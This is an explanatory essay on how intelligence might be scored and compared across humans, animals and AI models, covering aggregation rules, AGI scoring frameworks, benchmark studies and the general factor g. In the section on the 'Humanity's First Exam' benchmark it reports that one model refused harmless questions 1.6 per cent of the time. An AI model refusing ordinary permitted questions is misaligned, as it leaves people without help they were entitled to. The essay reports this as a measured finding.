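D'Ambrosio and Hedden study words such as "healthier", which combine several qualities. One person may have a stronger heart and another better joints, yet we often say that one is healthier overall. If Arrow's conditions applied to "healthier", we could only say who was healthier in some respect. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this implausible, and think many such words draw on more information than how things rank on each quality.

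The formulas we can use depend on the scales the scores are on. Adding scores requires equal steps and a common unit, but the zero can be arbitrary. Multiplying scores requires a true zero but no common unit, because doubling everyone's memory score doubles everyone's product and leaves the ranking unchanged. Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark proved that if every ability has its own ratio scale with no negative scores, and a few reasonable conditions hold, the ranking must come from multiplying the scores, each raised to a power that acts as its weight.

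Counting how many abilities reach a threshold is simpler, and the linguist Galit Sassoon has proposed that the word "intelligent" works this way. With a threshold of 60, Systems A and C each pass on four abilities and B passes on three. Raising the threshold to 80 reverses the ranking, because B still passes on three and the others pass on none. D'Ambrosio and Hedden object that such a rule can rank two agents as equal when one is better at everything. With a threshold of 60, an agent that scored 100 on every ability would tie with one that scored 60 on every ability.

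Real abilities may not have the same type of scale. Response times have a true zero, a rating for puzzle-solving may have equal steps but no true zero, and judges may only be able to rank stories by originality. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) discusses a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya about such mixtures, for cases where the abilities fall into two or more groups that we can't compare with one another. Any rule that meets conditions similar to Arrow's, and doesn't let tiny changes in scores overturn a clear ranking, must ignore all but one group.

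We could escape by finding a way to compare the groups, but Hedden and Nebel think it often makes no sense to compare amounts of such different things as a person's bravery and honesty. They argue instead that the theorem fails to distinguish changes of unit from real changes. If every number in a table of lengths doubles, someone may have switched from inches to half-inches, or the objects may be twice as long. Only the change of unit has to leave a ranking the same. For example, a rule might value remembering something for an extra day as much as responding one second faster. It would give the same ranking whether we measured in seconds or hours, because it refers to actual amounts of time.

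This shows that a ranking is possible, but not which exchange rate is correct. Hedden and Nebel don't propose one, and doubt that a single method would suit every concept. D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that comparisons like "healthier" are usually vague because several ways of combining the qualities are acceptable. Context can rule out some of these ways. For example, agility may matter less to a horse's athleticism than to a basketball player's.

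### How far a strength can make up for a weakness

Even with a common scale and equal weights for every ability, we would still have to decide how far a high score on one ability can make up for a low score on another (the degree of *compensation*). The table shows five rules that weight the four abilities equally.

| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 70 | 95 | 75 | B, C, A |
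| Arithmetic mean | 70 | 75 | 71.25 | B, C, A |
| Square-root mean | 70 | 69.9 | 71.2 | C, A, B |
| Geometric mean | 70 | 63.5 | 71.2 | C, A, B |
| Lowest score | 70 | 20 | 70 | A and C tie, then B |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The square-root mean averages the square roots of the scores and then squares the result. The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root.

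Under the arithmetic mean, ten extra points of reasoning always make up for ten missing points of memory. Under the geometric mean, proportions matter, so only doubling one score can make up for halving another. If B kept its memory score of 20 and had perfect scores on everything else, its geometric mean would be 66.9, still below A's. Raising its memory score to 32 would move it from last place to first. B's makers can therefore raise its geometric mean most by fixing its weakness, while a point gained anywhere raises its arithmetic mean by the same amount.

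The geometric mean depends heavily on which abilities are listed. A zero on any ability makes the whole result zero, so if we added the ability to sense electric fields in water, every human would score zero. The ranking also depends on where each scale's zero is set, so it is arbitrary if the zero is. Adding 100 to everyone's memory score, as if the scale had started 100 points lower, would put B first with about 99, against 89 for C and 87 for A. The arithmetic mean would keep the same order.

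How abilities combine in a job can give us a reason to prefer one rule over another. Suppose the scores are percentage chances of success. If a job consists of one task, equally likely to be of any of the four kinds, B succeeds 75 per cent of the time, C about 71 and A 70. If a job has four stages, one of each kind, and failure at any stage ruins it, we multiply the chances. Assuming that failures are independent, C then succeeds about 26 per cent of the time, A 24 and B only 16. So a plain average suits a set of separate tasks, while a product suits a long project in which every stage must succeed. Some published scores for artificial general intelligence (AGI) are plain averages, which allow a high score in one ability to fully offset a low score in another.

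### The case against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any single score for general intelligence would be arbitrary, however carefully it was constructed. They imagine someone sorting all cognitive tasks into types, weighting the types, measuring a system on each, and combining the results, perhaps with a penalty for severe incompetence at something important. Suppose Model X, built in this way, gives a system an intelligence of 3.56. They claim there is always a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

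Our invented agents support this claim. B can come first or last depending only on the degree of compensation, even with the same scores and equal weights. We had also fixed the four abilities and their scales in advance. A real test-maker has to choose all of these, and could defend many different combinations.

If scientists discovered that one underlying capacity explained success at every kind of task, we could choose the weights that tracked it best. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is such a capacity. It isn't clear, for example, that vision belongs with solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out of general intelligence would omit a large part of most people's cognition, but if we include it, we have to decide how much it counts. The same problem arises with accumulated knowledge and flexible reasoning, which are very different but both seem to matter. If abilities are only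 weakly related, any single number discards most of the information in a profile.

They think this matters especially for AI, which they call *strange intelligence* because its profile is so jagged, so a foolish mistake is poor evidence of low intelligence. For example, researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program mislabels it. Experiments that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019 indicated that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, although critics have taken such failures as proof that the programs understand nothing. Optical illusions fool humans just as absurdly, and we don't conclude that humans lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities we would expect in a person with that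 score.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, whose *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) contrasts AGI with *savant systems*, which far exceed humans in some respects and fall well short in others. Schneider argues that today's chatbots already surpass us in some ways, so they would have to get worse at some things to match a normal human. AI may therefore never go through a humanlike phase. People often expect AI to progress from narrow skills to human-level intelligence and then to superintelligence, and anyone waiting for the human-level stage as a warning could be caught off guard.

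Someone who believes in a single scale could accept all this and still argue that a savant system could reach an overall human level without a human profile, just as hikers who take different paths up a mountain all pass the three-quarter mark. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that this mountain has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark. They also point out that a graph of intelligence growing exponentially needs a scale of intelligence on its vertical axis. If no such scale exists, the graph must show the growth of something else, such as scores on a particular test.

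### Realists and pluralists

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a deeper disagreement behind such disputes, between *realists* and *pluralists* about intelligence. Realists believe that a single universal process makes any system intelligent, that science can discover it, and that we can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists believe that there are many kinds of intelligence, each tied to particular bodies and surroundings, and that no common standard applies to them all. The paper counts Legg and Hutter's formula as realist because adding up rewards from different environments assumes that those rewards are comparable.

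The dispute has been illustrated with desert ants, which find their way home by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked. This works well in a featureless desert but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. Pluralists conclude that no method of navigation is best everywhere. Realists answer that ants and humans solve the same abstract problem, how to plan a route under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists respond that this shared problem exists only in the mind of the person analysing the behaviour.

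The strongest pluralist claims seem exaggerated. Oldenburg and colleagues describe an argument that a fair comparison must account for the exact pairing of an agent with its environment, so we can only compare an agent with itself. But we could release an ant and a small robot in the same desert and see which returns to its starting point more often. They would face the same test, even if they approached it differently. Pluralism also makes the word "intelligent" less useful, because every surviving species is intelligent if any way of coping with one's own surroundings counts. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that pluralists could instead compare agents by other properties, such as efficiency or danger to others.

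Realism doesn't guarantee a ranking either. Oldenburg and colleagues note that believing in an optimal form of intelligence doesn't commit realists to ranking every system, because different systems might be optimal under different resource limits. Even with one agreed ideal, we would need a way to measure distance from it. Whether an oval or a hexagon is closer to a perfect circle, for example, depends on whether we compare their areas, outlines or corners. So a realist who discovered the universal process might still have to choose weights.

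People can also combine the two positions. A researcher might believe that all intelligence depends on one process, but test each ability separately because nobody yet knows how to measure that process.

### Rankings that survive and weights with a purpose

Sen's intersection approach requires a ranking to hold under every sensible way of combining scores. Some rankings do, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim about rival models can't apply to every pair of agents. They themselves accept that chess programs are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

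This doesn't refute their main conclusion, because a partial order is not a single scale. But it means we can reject the scale without giving up every comparison. How many comparisons remain depends on which agents we rank. Agreement is likely when one agent is far ahead on most abilities and not far behind on the rest. It is much less likely when a human and an AI system are each far ahead on different abilities.

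Another reply is that a stated purpose, such as a month-long project, can determine both the weights and how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses. Model X and Model Y are no longer equally plausible once we know what the score is for. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this, since they say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments "of interest".

The drawback is that the ranking applies only to that purpose. Even a very broad purpose, such as doing all the paid work in an economy, may not give a ranking that deserves to be called general. If we weighted each ability by how much employers pay for it, two agents could swap places because wages had changed, even if their abilities had not. Employers once paid people to do arithmetic all day, for example, but machines have made that skill cheap.

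## Scoring machines on human cognitive abilities

The goal of finding out whether a machine has matched a human mind can settle which abilities to list. A tester with this goal can start from the human abilities that psychologists have already catalogued.

### From a catalogue of abilities to a score

The *Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory* (CHC) is based on more than a century of test results. Researchers gave people many different tests, then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. The theory arranges abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding a path through a maze. The middle layer groups these into about 16 broad abilities, such as reasoning and working memory. The top layer is a general factor, *g*.

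In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) turned this catalogue into a score. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". Ten domains are worth 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
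| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for the first three domains, which people mostly learn at school, but only 28 of the other 70. It scored zero for storage, which covers tasks such as summarizing the ending of a novel that the user shared the day before. In retrieval, it earned none of the four points available for not making up answers. One sample question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place.

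A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because it could not take in images or sound. We saw earlier that people don't usually think an added sense makes a mind more intelligent. Part of this gain came from interpreting what the new senses took in, but GPT-5 also earned 2 points for generating images and 2 for the quality of its voice.

Hendrycks and colleagues give the domains equal weights to reward breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. The abilities within the domains have different weights. For example, inferring a rule from examples is worth 4 points, while planning is worth 1, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and people grade the results by hand, so two graders could give the same system different totals.

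A score of 100 is more demanding than it sounds, because it requires mastery of all ten domains. One sample question gives the first three terms of a geometric sequence as *a*, 720 and *b*, and asks for the sum of the digits of the smallest possible *b*. Many graduates would get this wrong. Burnell and colleagues criticize existing tests of progress towards AGI, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Without such a comparison, we don't know what a typical graduate would score.

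Hendrycks and colleagues warn that strengths can hide weaknesses. A model with no lasting memory can reread an entire project every time it starts work, but this takes a lot of computation and eventually fails as the project grows. They call such workarounds "capability contortions". They also warn that a system with a total score of 90 but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

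### Making weak domains count for more

GPT-5's profile resembles that of the forgetful System B, whose rank depended on how far its strengths could make up for its memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies a range of averages to the two models' scores, using the formula

*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) ÷ 10)^(1/*p*),

where *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the domain scores as percentages. Lowering *p* makes low scores count for more. The formula gives the ordinary mean when *p* is 1, and the square-root mean when *p* is 0.5. It doesn't work at 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean there, which is the value it approaches. When *p* is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is how we average speeds over equal distances. A driver who covers half a route at 100 kilometres an hour and half at 10 averages only about 18.

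| | *p* = 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Fourati starts from a score of 58 for GPT-5, one point higher than in the table of domains. Fourati's proposed overall score, in the last column, is the area under the curve of *M*(*p*) between −1 and 1, divided by the width of that range. By this measure, GPT-5 scores more than three times as high as GPT-4 but is only about a quarter of the way to AGI.

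The value of 16 depends almost entirely on how zeros are handled. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, described as a minimum detectable competence. Using 1 per cent instead raises GPT-5's geometric mean to about 39, even though no tester could tell a true ability of 1 per cent from one of a millionth.

Fourati also simulates a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 per cent for storage and is otherwise the same. The ordinary mean rises by 3 points, but the geometric mean rises from 16 to about 55. That increase seems far too large for a modest improvement in memory, although an improvement in a missing ability may well be worth more than its share of the points.

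Fourati supports the stricter score by noting that GPT-5's 24 is closer than 58 is to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles on which two versions of it scored about 10 and 18 per cent. This similarity is weak evidence, because puzzle designers can raise or lower the results by choosing easier or harder puzzles.

### Abilities that support one another

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that intelligence is more like a biological species than a checklist. Members of a species share many features because processes such as reproduction and common ancestry keep them together. Similarly, a person's abilities support one another. Someone whose working memory suffers under stress can compensate by focusing on what matters most and relying more on long-term knowledge. Reynolds would therefore give more weight to abilities that other abilities depend on,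 and check whether a system's abilities last.

To illustrate the first idea, Reynolds suggests weights of 14 per cent for reasoning, 13 each for knowledge and mathematics, 12 each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8 each for vision and hearing, 7 each for the two kinds of long-term memory, and 6 for speed. These are based partly on how closely each ability is related to *g* in humans. Reynolds's main example of a fault in equal weighting is that a system can score well without being able to store memories. Yet under these weights, GPT-5's score rises from 57 to about 64, because storage counts for less and the subjects GPT-5 is good at count for more. Reynolds calls the weights provisional, but the example shows that weights based on human test results don't necessarily penalize the weaknesses that matter most in machines.

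The second, more promising idea is Reynolds's proposal to measure separately whether a system retains what it has learned, corrects its mistakes over repeated attempts, and keeps the same profile shape when conditions change. If a model scored 70 per cent on reasoning today and 30 per cent on similar problems tomorrow, a single test today would miss the drop. The measure of shape is (1 + *r*) ÷ 2, where *r* is the correlation between a system's original and later domain scores, averaged over several changes of conditions. It should be published alongside the scores, because a system whose scores halved in every domain would still get a perfect 1.

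### Profiles compared with people

Burnell and colleagues propose a profile that ranks a system on each of ten faculties against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The profile has no overall total. The testers would keep the questions private so that developers could not train on them, and an independent group would check the results.

Burnell and colleagues' list of faculties is less academic than that of Hendrycks and colleagues. It includes social cognition and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) as separate faculties, but not mathematics or literacy. On the Hendrycks scale, working out what other people think is worth 2 points out of 100. Burnell and colleagues found few good tests of attention, learning, metacognition or social cognition, and in March 2026 they announced a public contest to create some of the missing evaluations.

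They describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half the people in the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the system might match very few people on all ten at once. Even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, a system just above the median on each faculty would beat only about 1 person in 11 on all ten.

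The highest benchmark, the 99th percentile on every faculty, supports the much stronger claim that at least 90 per cent of people could not beat the system on any of the ten faculties. At most 1 per cent could beat it on any given faculty, so at most 10 per cent could beat it on one or more.

### Tiers of evidence

Chen and colleagues, who argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence, infer general intelligence from accumulating evidence rather than from a score. They sort this evidence into three tiers. The first includes passing school exams, holding a conversation and doing simple reasoning. The second includes winning medals at international competitions, solving doctoral-level problems in several fields and giving useful help with research. The third is making revolutionary discoveries and consistently outdoing the best human experts. They argued that AI models had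 reached the first two tiers, and that the third can't be a requirement because hardly any humans reach it.

This resembles how we judge people, since nobody tests a new colleague's working memory before deciding that the colleague is generally intelligent. But the tiers list only successes and don't specify how much a failure should count. GPT-5 loses 10 points on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues because it lacks long-term storage, while someone using the tiers could treat that lack as a limitation of an intelligent system, like amnesia in a person.

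Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under a definition based on task performance. It did not support the claim under the definition based on human psychological tests, and there was too little evidence to decide under definitions based on replacing workers. More test results won't resolve this kind of disagreement, because the definitions measure different things.

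### Performance and competence

All these methods rely on tests, and a test can be unfair to one kind of mind. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics to this problem. *Competence* is what a system knows, and *performance* is what it does when it tries to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim".

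Developmental psychologists have long had to separate what babies know from what they can do. A baby who drops a favourite toy may understand gravity but have poor control of its hands. When researchers showed babies objects that appeared to float in mid-air, the babies stared at them for longer than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected unsupported objects to fall.

Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but this could be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. To test this, researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky with a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, so the failure probably wasn't due to his vocal tract.

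Firestone recommends three ways to compare humans and machines more fairly: giving machines human limitations, giving humans machine limitations, and adapting the task to each. An image-recognition program, for instance, may have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can describe a picture in any words. The human eye sees sharply only at the centre of its view, while a program may receive the whole picture in equal detail.

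Adapting the task makes it harder to say that both sides took the same test. The chimpanzee Ayumu remembered numerals better than students did, but his lead disappeared, at least for five numerals, once people practised. Practice removed an unfair difference, but a tester who gives one side enough help may create the ability instead of revealing it.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A test can also overstate a system's abilities. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses this problem in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her 2025 NeurIPS keynote. One of her examples is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A 1904 investigation concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't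 know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was stopping when he saw tiny changes in the questioner's expression.

Another example is a 2007 experiment in which babies watched a puppet struggle up a hill. One character helped it to the top and another pushed it down. The babies nearly always reached for the helper, which suggested that they preferred kindness. Five years later, another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When it bounced in both scenes, the babies chose the two characters equally often. The first team disputed this explanation, but in 2024 a much larger study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell thinks AI research has too little of this kind of argument, in which researchers design experiments to test each other's explanations.

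Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for alternative explanations of AI models' success at grid puzzles. For *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, they gave three models 480 puzzles designed to be easy for people. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers also asked for the rule in words. When the models received the grids as numbers standing for colours, the best model, OpenAI's o3, got 77 per cent right, compared with 73 per cent for people who saw pictures.

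In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. Mitchell reports that when the models answered correctly, they had stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for people.

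When the models saw pictures, o3's accuracy without programming tools fell to about 6 per cent, but many of the rules that it and the other models stated were correct. They often understood the puzzle but misjudged details such as the size of the grid. Accuracy alone therefore overestimated their grasp of the intended ideas when they received numbers and underestimated it when they received pictures.

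These were 2025 models. The first half of the finding also depends on what counts as competence. Beger and colleagues say that a rule that fits the examples isn't incorrect just because it was unintended. A model that receives numbers can't know that their order is meant to be irrelevant. Its rule may show that it doesn't think like a human, which is different from reasoning badly. But an unintended rule is a weakness when it fails on the next puzzle.

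### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

People who succeed at hard tasks can usually do easy ones too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this holds for AI. Its 544 questions include tasks such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and naming the colours of certain letters in a neon sign.

The exam consists of 136 families of four closely related questions. The researchers started each family by writing a question that at least one of five AI models got wrong at least once in four tries. Four people then tried it without tools, and the researchers kept it only if at least three succeeded. They also removed families with ambiguous questions or doubtful answers. Each of the 18 models in the final test answered every question six times. From these results, the researchers estimated how often a model would get all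 16 answers right if it tried each of a family's four questions four times.

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 answers in a family right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Every model almost always got at least one of its 16 attempts right. A test that credits the best of several attempts would therefore have shown hardly any difference between the first and last models in the table.

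Some fall in the second column is inevitable, because even rare errors add up over 16 answers. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, it would get a whole family right only about 70 per cent of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

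The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable. After the researchers removed the questions that people found hardest, people answered the first questions of the remaining families correctly 90.8 per cent of the time, slightly below the single-try score of every model in the top 12. Each person answered a question only once, so there is no human figure to compare with the second column. If people's errors were random slips at that rate, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21 per cent of the time. Their errors are probably concentrated on certain questions too, but nobody has measured this.

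The exam shows that different tasks are easy for humans and machines. On the full set of candidate questions, people did worst at mathematical and rule-following tasks (76 per cent) and best at vision (84 per cent). On the questions that remained, the models averaged 98 per cent at mathematical and rule-following tasks and 83 per cent at vision. Because the two sets of questions differ, only the order of the scores can be compared, not the scores themselves. The pattern also held for narrower kinds of task, such as logical deduction, which was the hardest for people but which the models almost always got right.

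Some of the failures look like problems of performance. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6 per cent of the time, although the questions were harmless, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its score from 63.0 to 67.4 per cent. Giving Gemini 4 Carbon more time to reason raised its score for getting whole families right from 55 to 98 per cent in mathematical and rule-following tasks, so it evidently had the ability. In vision tasks, the extra time raised its score only from 67 to 70 per cent. By the logic of the chimpanzee experiment, this suggests a real weakness in vision, although the cause could still be an obstacle that extra reasoning doesn't remove.

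### Abilities that humans lack

A scale based on human abilities gives no credit for anything humans can't do. GPT-5 already scored 10 out of 10 for mathematics in 2025. Kelly and colleagues mention that AI has since contributed to formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, but a model that could do such work would get the same score. It would also gain no points for perceiving its surroundings by laser.

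Hendrycks and colleagues set out to measure whether AI has matched an educated person, not how far it has surpassed one. They deliberately exclude physical skills and the combined expertise of all educated people. Burnell and colleagues also chose human cognition as their reference point, and leave abilities that only machines have for later versions.

This is a good defence of the scale for its stated purpose. A system with 100 points would match or exceed the chosen human standard in every domain, so its strengths couldn't be hiding a weakness in any of them. But this doesn't justify using lower totals to rank minds. A machine with 90 points might be far better than any human at mathematics but unable to remember the previous day, and its score wouldn't make it nine-tenths as intelligent as a person. Two machines could also have the same total even if one were much better at everything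 on which both had full marks.

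## The general factor in humans, animals and AI models

The choice of weights would hardly matter if the agent that reasons best also read and remembered best, and so on down the ranking, because almost any average would then put the agents in the same order. People who are better at one of these abilities do tend to be better at the others, which is why the Cattell-Horn-Carroll catalogue has a general factor, *g*, at the top.

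### Spearman's finding

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Correlation*, which measures this tendency, is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a perfect straight-line relationship, 0 when they have no straight-line relationship, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Among the schoolchildren Spearman studied, marks in French and English correlated at 0.67. Psychologists call the pattern of positive correlations across tests the *positive manifold*. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation across a wide range of human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

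Spearman explained the pattern by a single hidden quantity. In the one-factor model,

score = loading × *g* + remainder,

where scores and *g* are both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The loading is how strongly a test depends on *g*. The remainder is everything peculiar to that test, including luck on the day. Remainders have nothing to do with *g* or with one another, so two tests can correlate only through *g*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 therefore correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in a test's scores that *g* accounts for, which is also 64 per cent here.

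We can't observe *g*, but we can calculate the tests' loadings from their correlations. Suppose the two tests that correlate at 0.64 each correlate at 0.40 with a third test. If we multiply the two correlations that involve the first test and divide by the one that doesn't, we get 0.64 × 0.40 ÷ 0.40 = 0.64, the square of its loading. The first test's loading is therefore 0.8, and the third test's is 0.40 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. With four or more tests, there are more correlations than loadings, so the model can fail to fit the data. It fits human data only roughly. For example, verbal tests correlate with one another more than *g* alone would predict, so psychologists add broad abilities below *g* in the model.

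The general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in human test scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites evidence that *g* scores from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95. Two testers who disagree about which tests to include will therefore still rank people in much the same order, which is an advantage over a total with hand-picked weights.

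### Why scores rise together

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it. Spearman believed in such a cause and thought of it as mental energy. Others have proposed the speed or efficiency of nerve cells, or a particular network of brain regions. If one of these proposals is right, people differ in some basic resource that every test draws on.

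Han van der Maas and colleagues showed in 2006 that the same correlations can arise without a common cause if abilities help one another grow. For example, reading well gives a child more to reason about, and reasoning well helps them understand more of what they read. In a simplified version of the model with two abilities, each ends up at its natural limit plus half the final level of the other. The table applies this to four invented children.

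| Child | Natural limits (reading, reasoning) | Final levels (reading, reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 30 | 60, 60 |
| 2 | 30, 60 | 80, 100 |
| 3 | 60, 30 | 100, 80 |
| 4 | 60, 60 | 120, 120 |

The natural limits are uncorrelated because every combination occurs once, but the final levels correlate at 0.8. A psychologist who tested the children only as adults would find a strong general factor, even though there was none in their natural limits.

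Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed another explanation in 2016, called process overlap theory. Every test requires several mental processes, and some of these, such as controlling attention, are needed for nearly all tests. If two tests each depend equally on five unrelated processes and have three in common, their scores correlate at 0.6. Kovacs and Conway add that the widely shared processes act as bottlenecks, so someone who loses track of a puzzle halfway through will fail it, however good their spatial imagination.

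A bottleneck might also explain why Spearman found stronger correlations between test scores among people of low ability. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, reports that the average correlation was 0.47 in Spearman's normal-ability group and 0.78 in his low-ability group, as we would expect if a weak central process holds all of a person's scores down to a similar level. Many later studies found the same pattern, but it may be an artefact of giving both groups the same questions. When Gerard Fogarty and Lazar Stankov gave harder problems to the abler group in 1995, that group had the higher correlations. Hernández-Orallo didn't find the effect in programs that had competed at video games or in very simple artificial agents.

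These explanations can all fit the same table of correlations, so we can't use the table to determine which is right. But they have different implications for comparing minds. If *g* is a resource in the brain, we could hope to find it in another species and measure it. If it results from growth or overlap, it is more like a stock market index, which is a useful summary of many prices but doesn't cause any of them.

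### What g can rank

A *g* score is a position within a population. If everyone's memory and reasoning ability doubled, nobody's *g* score would change, because the scale would be reset to the new average. A lone agent could have any number of capabilities but no *g* score, since correlations require several agents that differ. According to Hernández-Orallo, the positive manifold depends on both the tests and the population.

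The general factor depends heavily on the population used to calculate it, as systems A, B and C show. Across the three, reasoning and memory correlate at −0.98, because B has the best reasoning and by far the worst memory. Memory would therefore load negatively on the main factor, and B would rank first partly because of its poor memory. We could instead use the loadings from a human population, in which every ability counts positively. This would give B a score, but the one-factor model would fit B very badly, since hardly any human scores 95 on one ability and 20 on the other.

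We can apply one population's loadings to another only if the tests measure the same thing in both, which psychologists call *measurement invariance*. Roughly, two individuals with the same *g* should have the same expected score on every test, whichever group they belong to. A Korean vocabulary test might have a high loading among people who grew up in Seoul, but among people in Madrid it would show who had studied Korean. Similarly, being quick at arithmetic is some evidence that a person can follow a complicated argument, but not that a calculator can.

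Yudkowsky has a more basic objection to using *g* in discussions of artificial intelligence. Someone trying to build the first flying machine should ask how birds stay in the air at all, not whether some "Fly-Q" predicts which pigeons fly faster and turn more tightly. All healthy pigeons have wings, so wings explain none of the differences between them. Likewise, nearly all humans presumably have whatever lets humans but not chimpanzees learn engineering, so a factor based on differences between humans would miss it. Yudkowsky still counts *g* as some evidence that general intelligence exists, but thinks the gap between humans and chimpanzees is much stronger evidence.

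The analogy works best for a population whose members are alike. If we added ostriches and penguins to the pigeons, the main factor in flying ability would mostly reflect whether a bird's wings can lift it. AI models vary far more than people do, so a factor among them might capture something more fundamental, or it might only capture how old the models are.

### Animals

Researchers have reported general factors in several other species. Ilić and Gignac mention orangutans, dogs and deer. In a well-known 2003 study, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including finding their way around and telling smells apart. The mice's scores on all the tasks were positively correlated, and a single factor accounted for 38 per cent of the variation. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed such work in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017) and concluded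 that the evidence was consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. But they said researchers still had to check, especially in primates, whether the statistical factor reflected general intelligence.

Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues were more doubtful in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (2020). They pooled 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks and found an average of 0.185, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. That average is well under half the usual figure for humans.

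The mouse result is not much stronger than this average, although its percentage looks much higher. With five tasks, the main component accounts for at least 20 per cent of the variation even if the tasks are unrelated. If every pair of tasks correlates at 0.185, it accounts for about 35 per cent. A figure of 38 per cent corresponds to an average correlation of a little over 0.2. Percentages of variation are therefore hard to compare between studies that used different numbers of tests.

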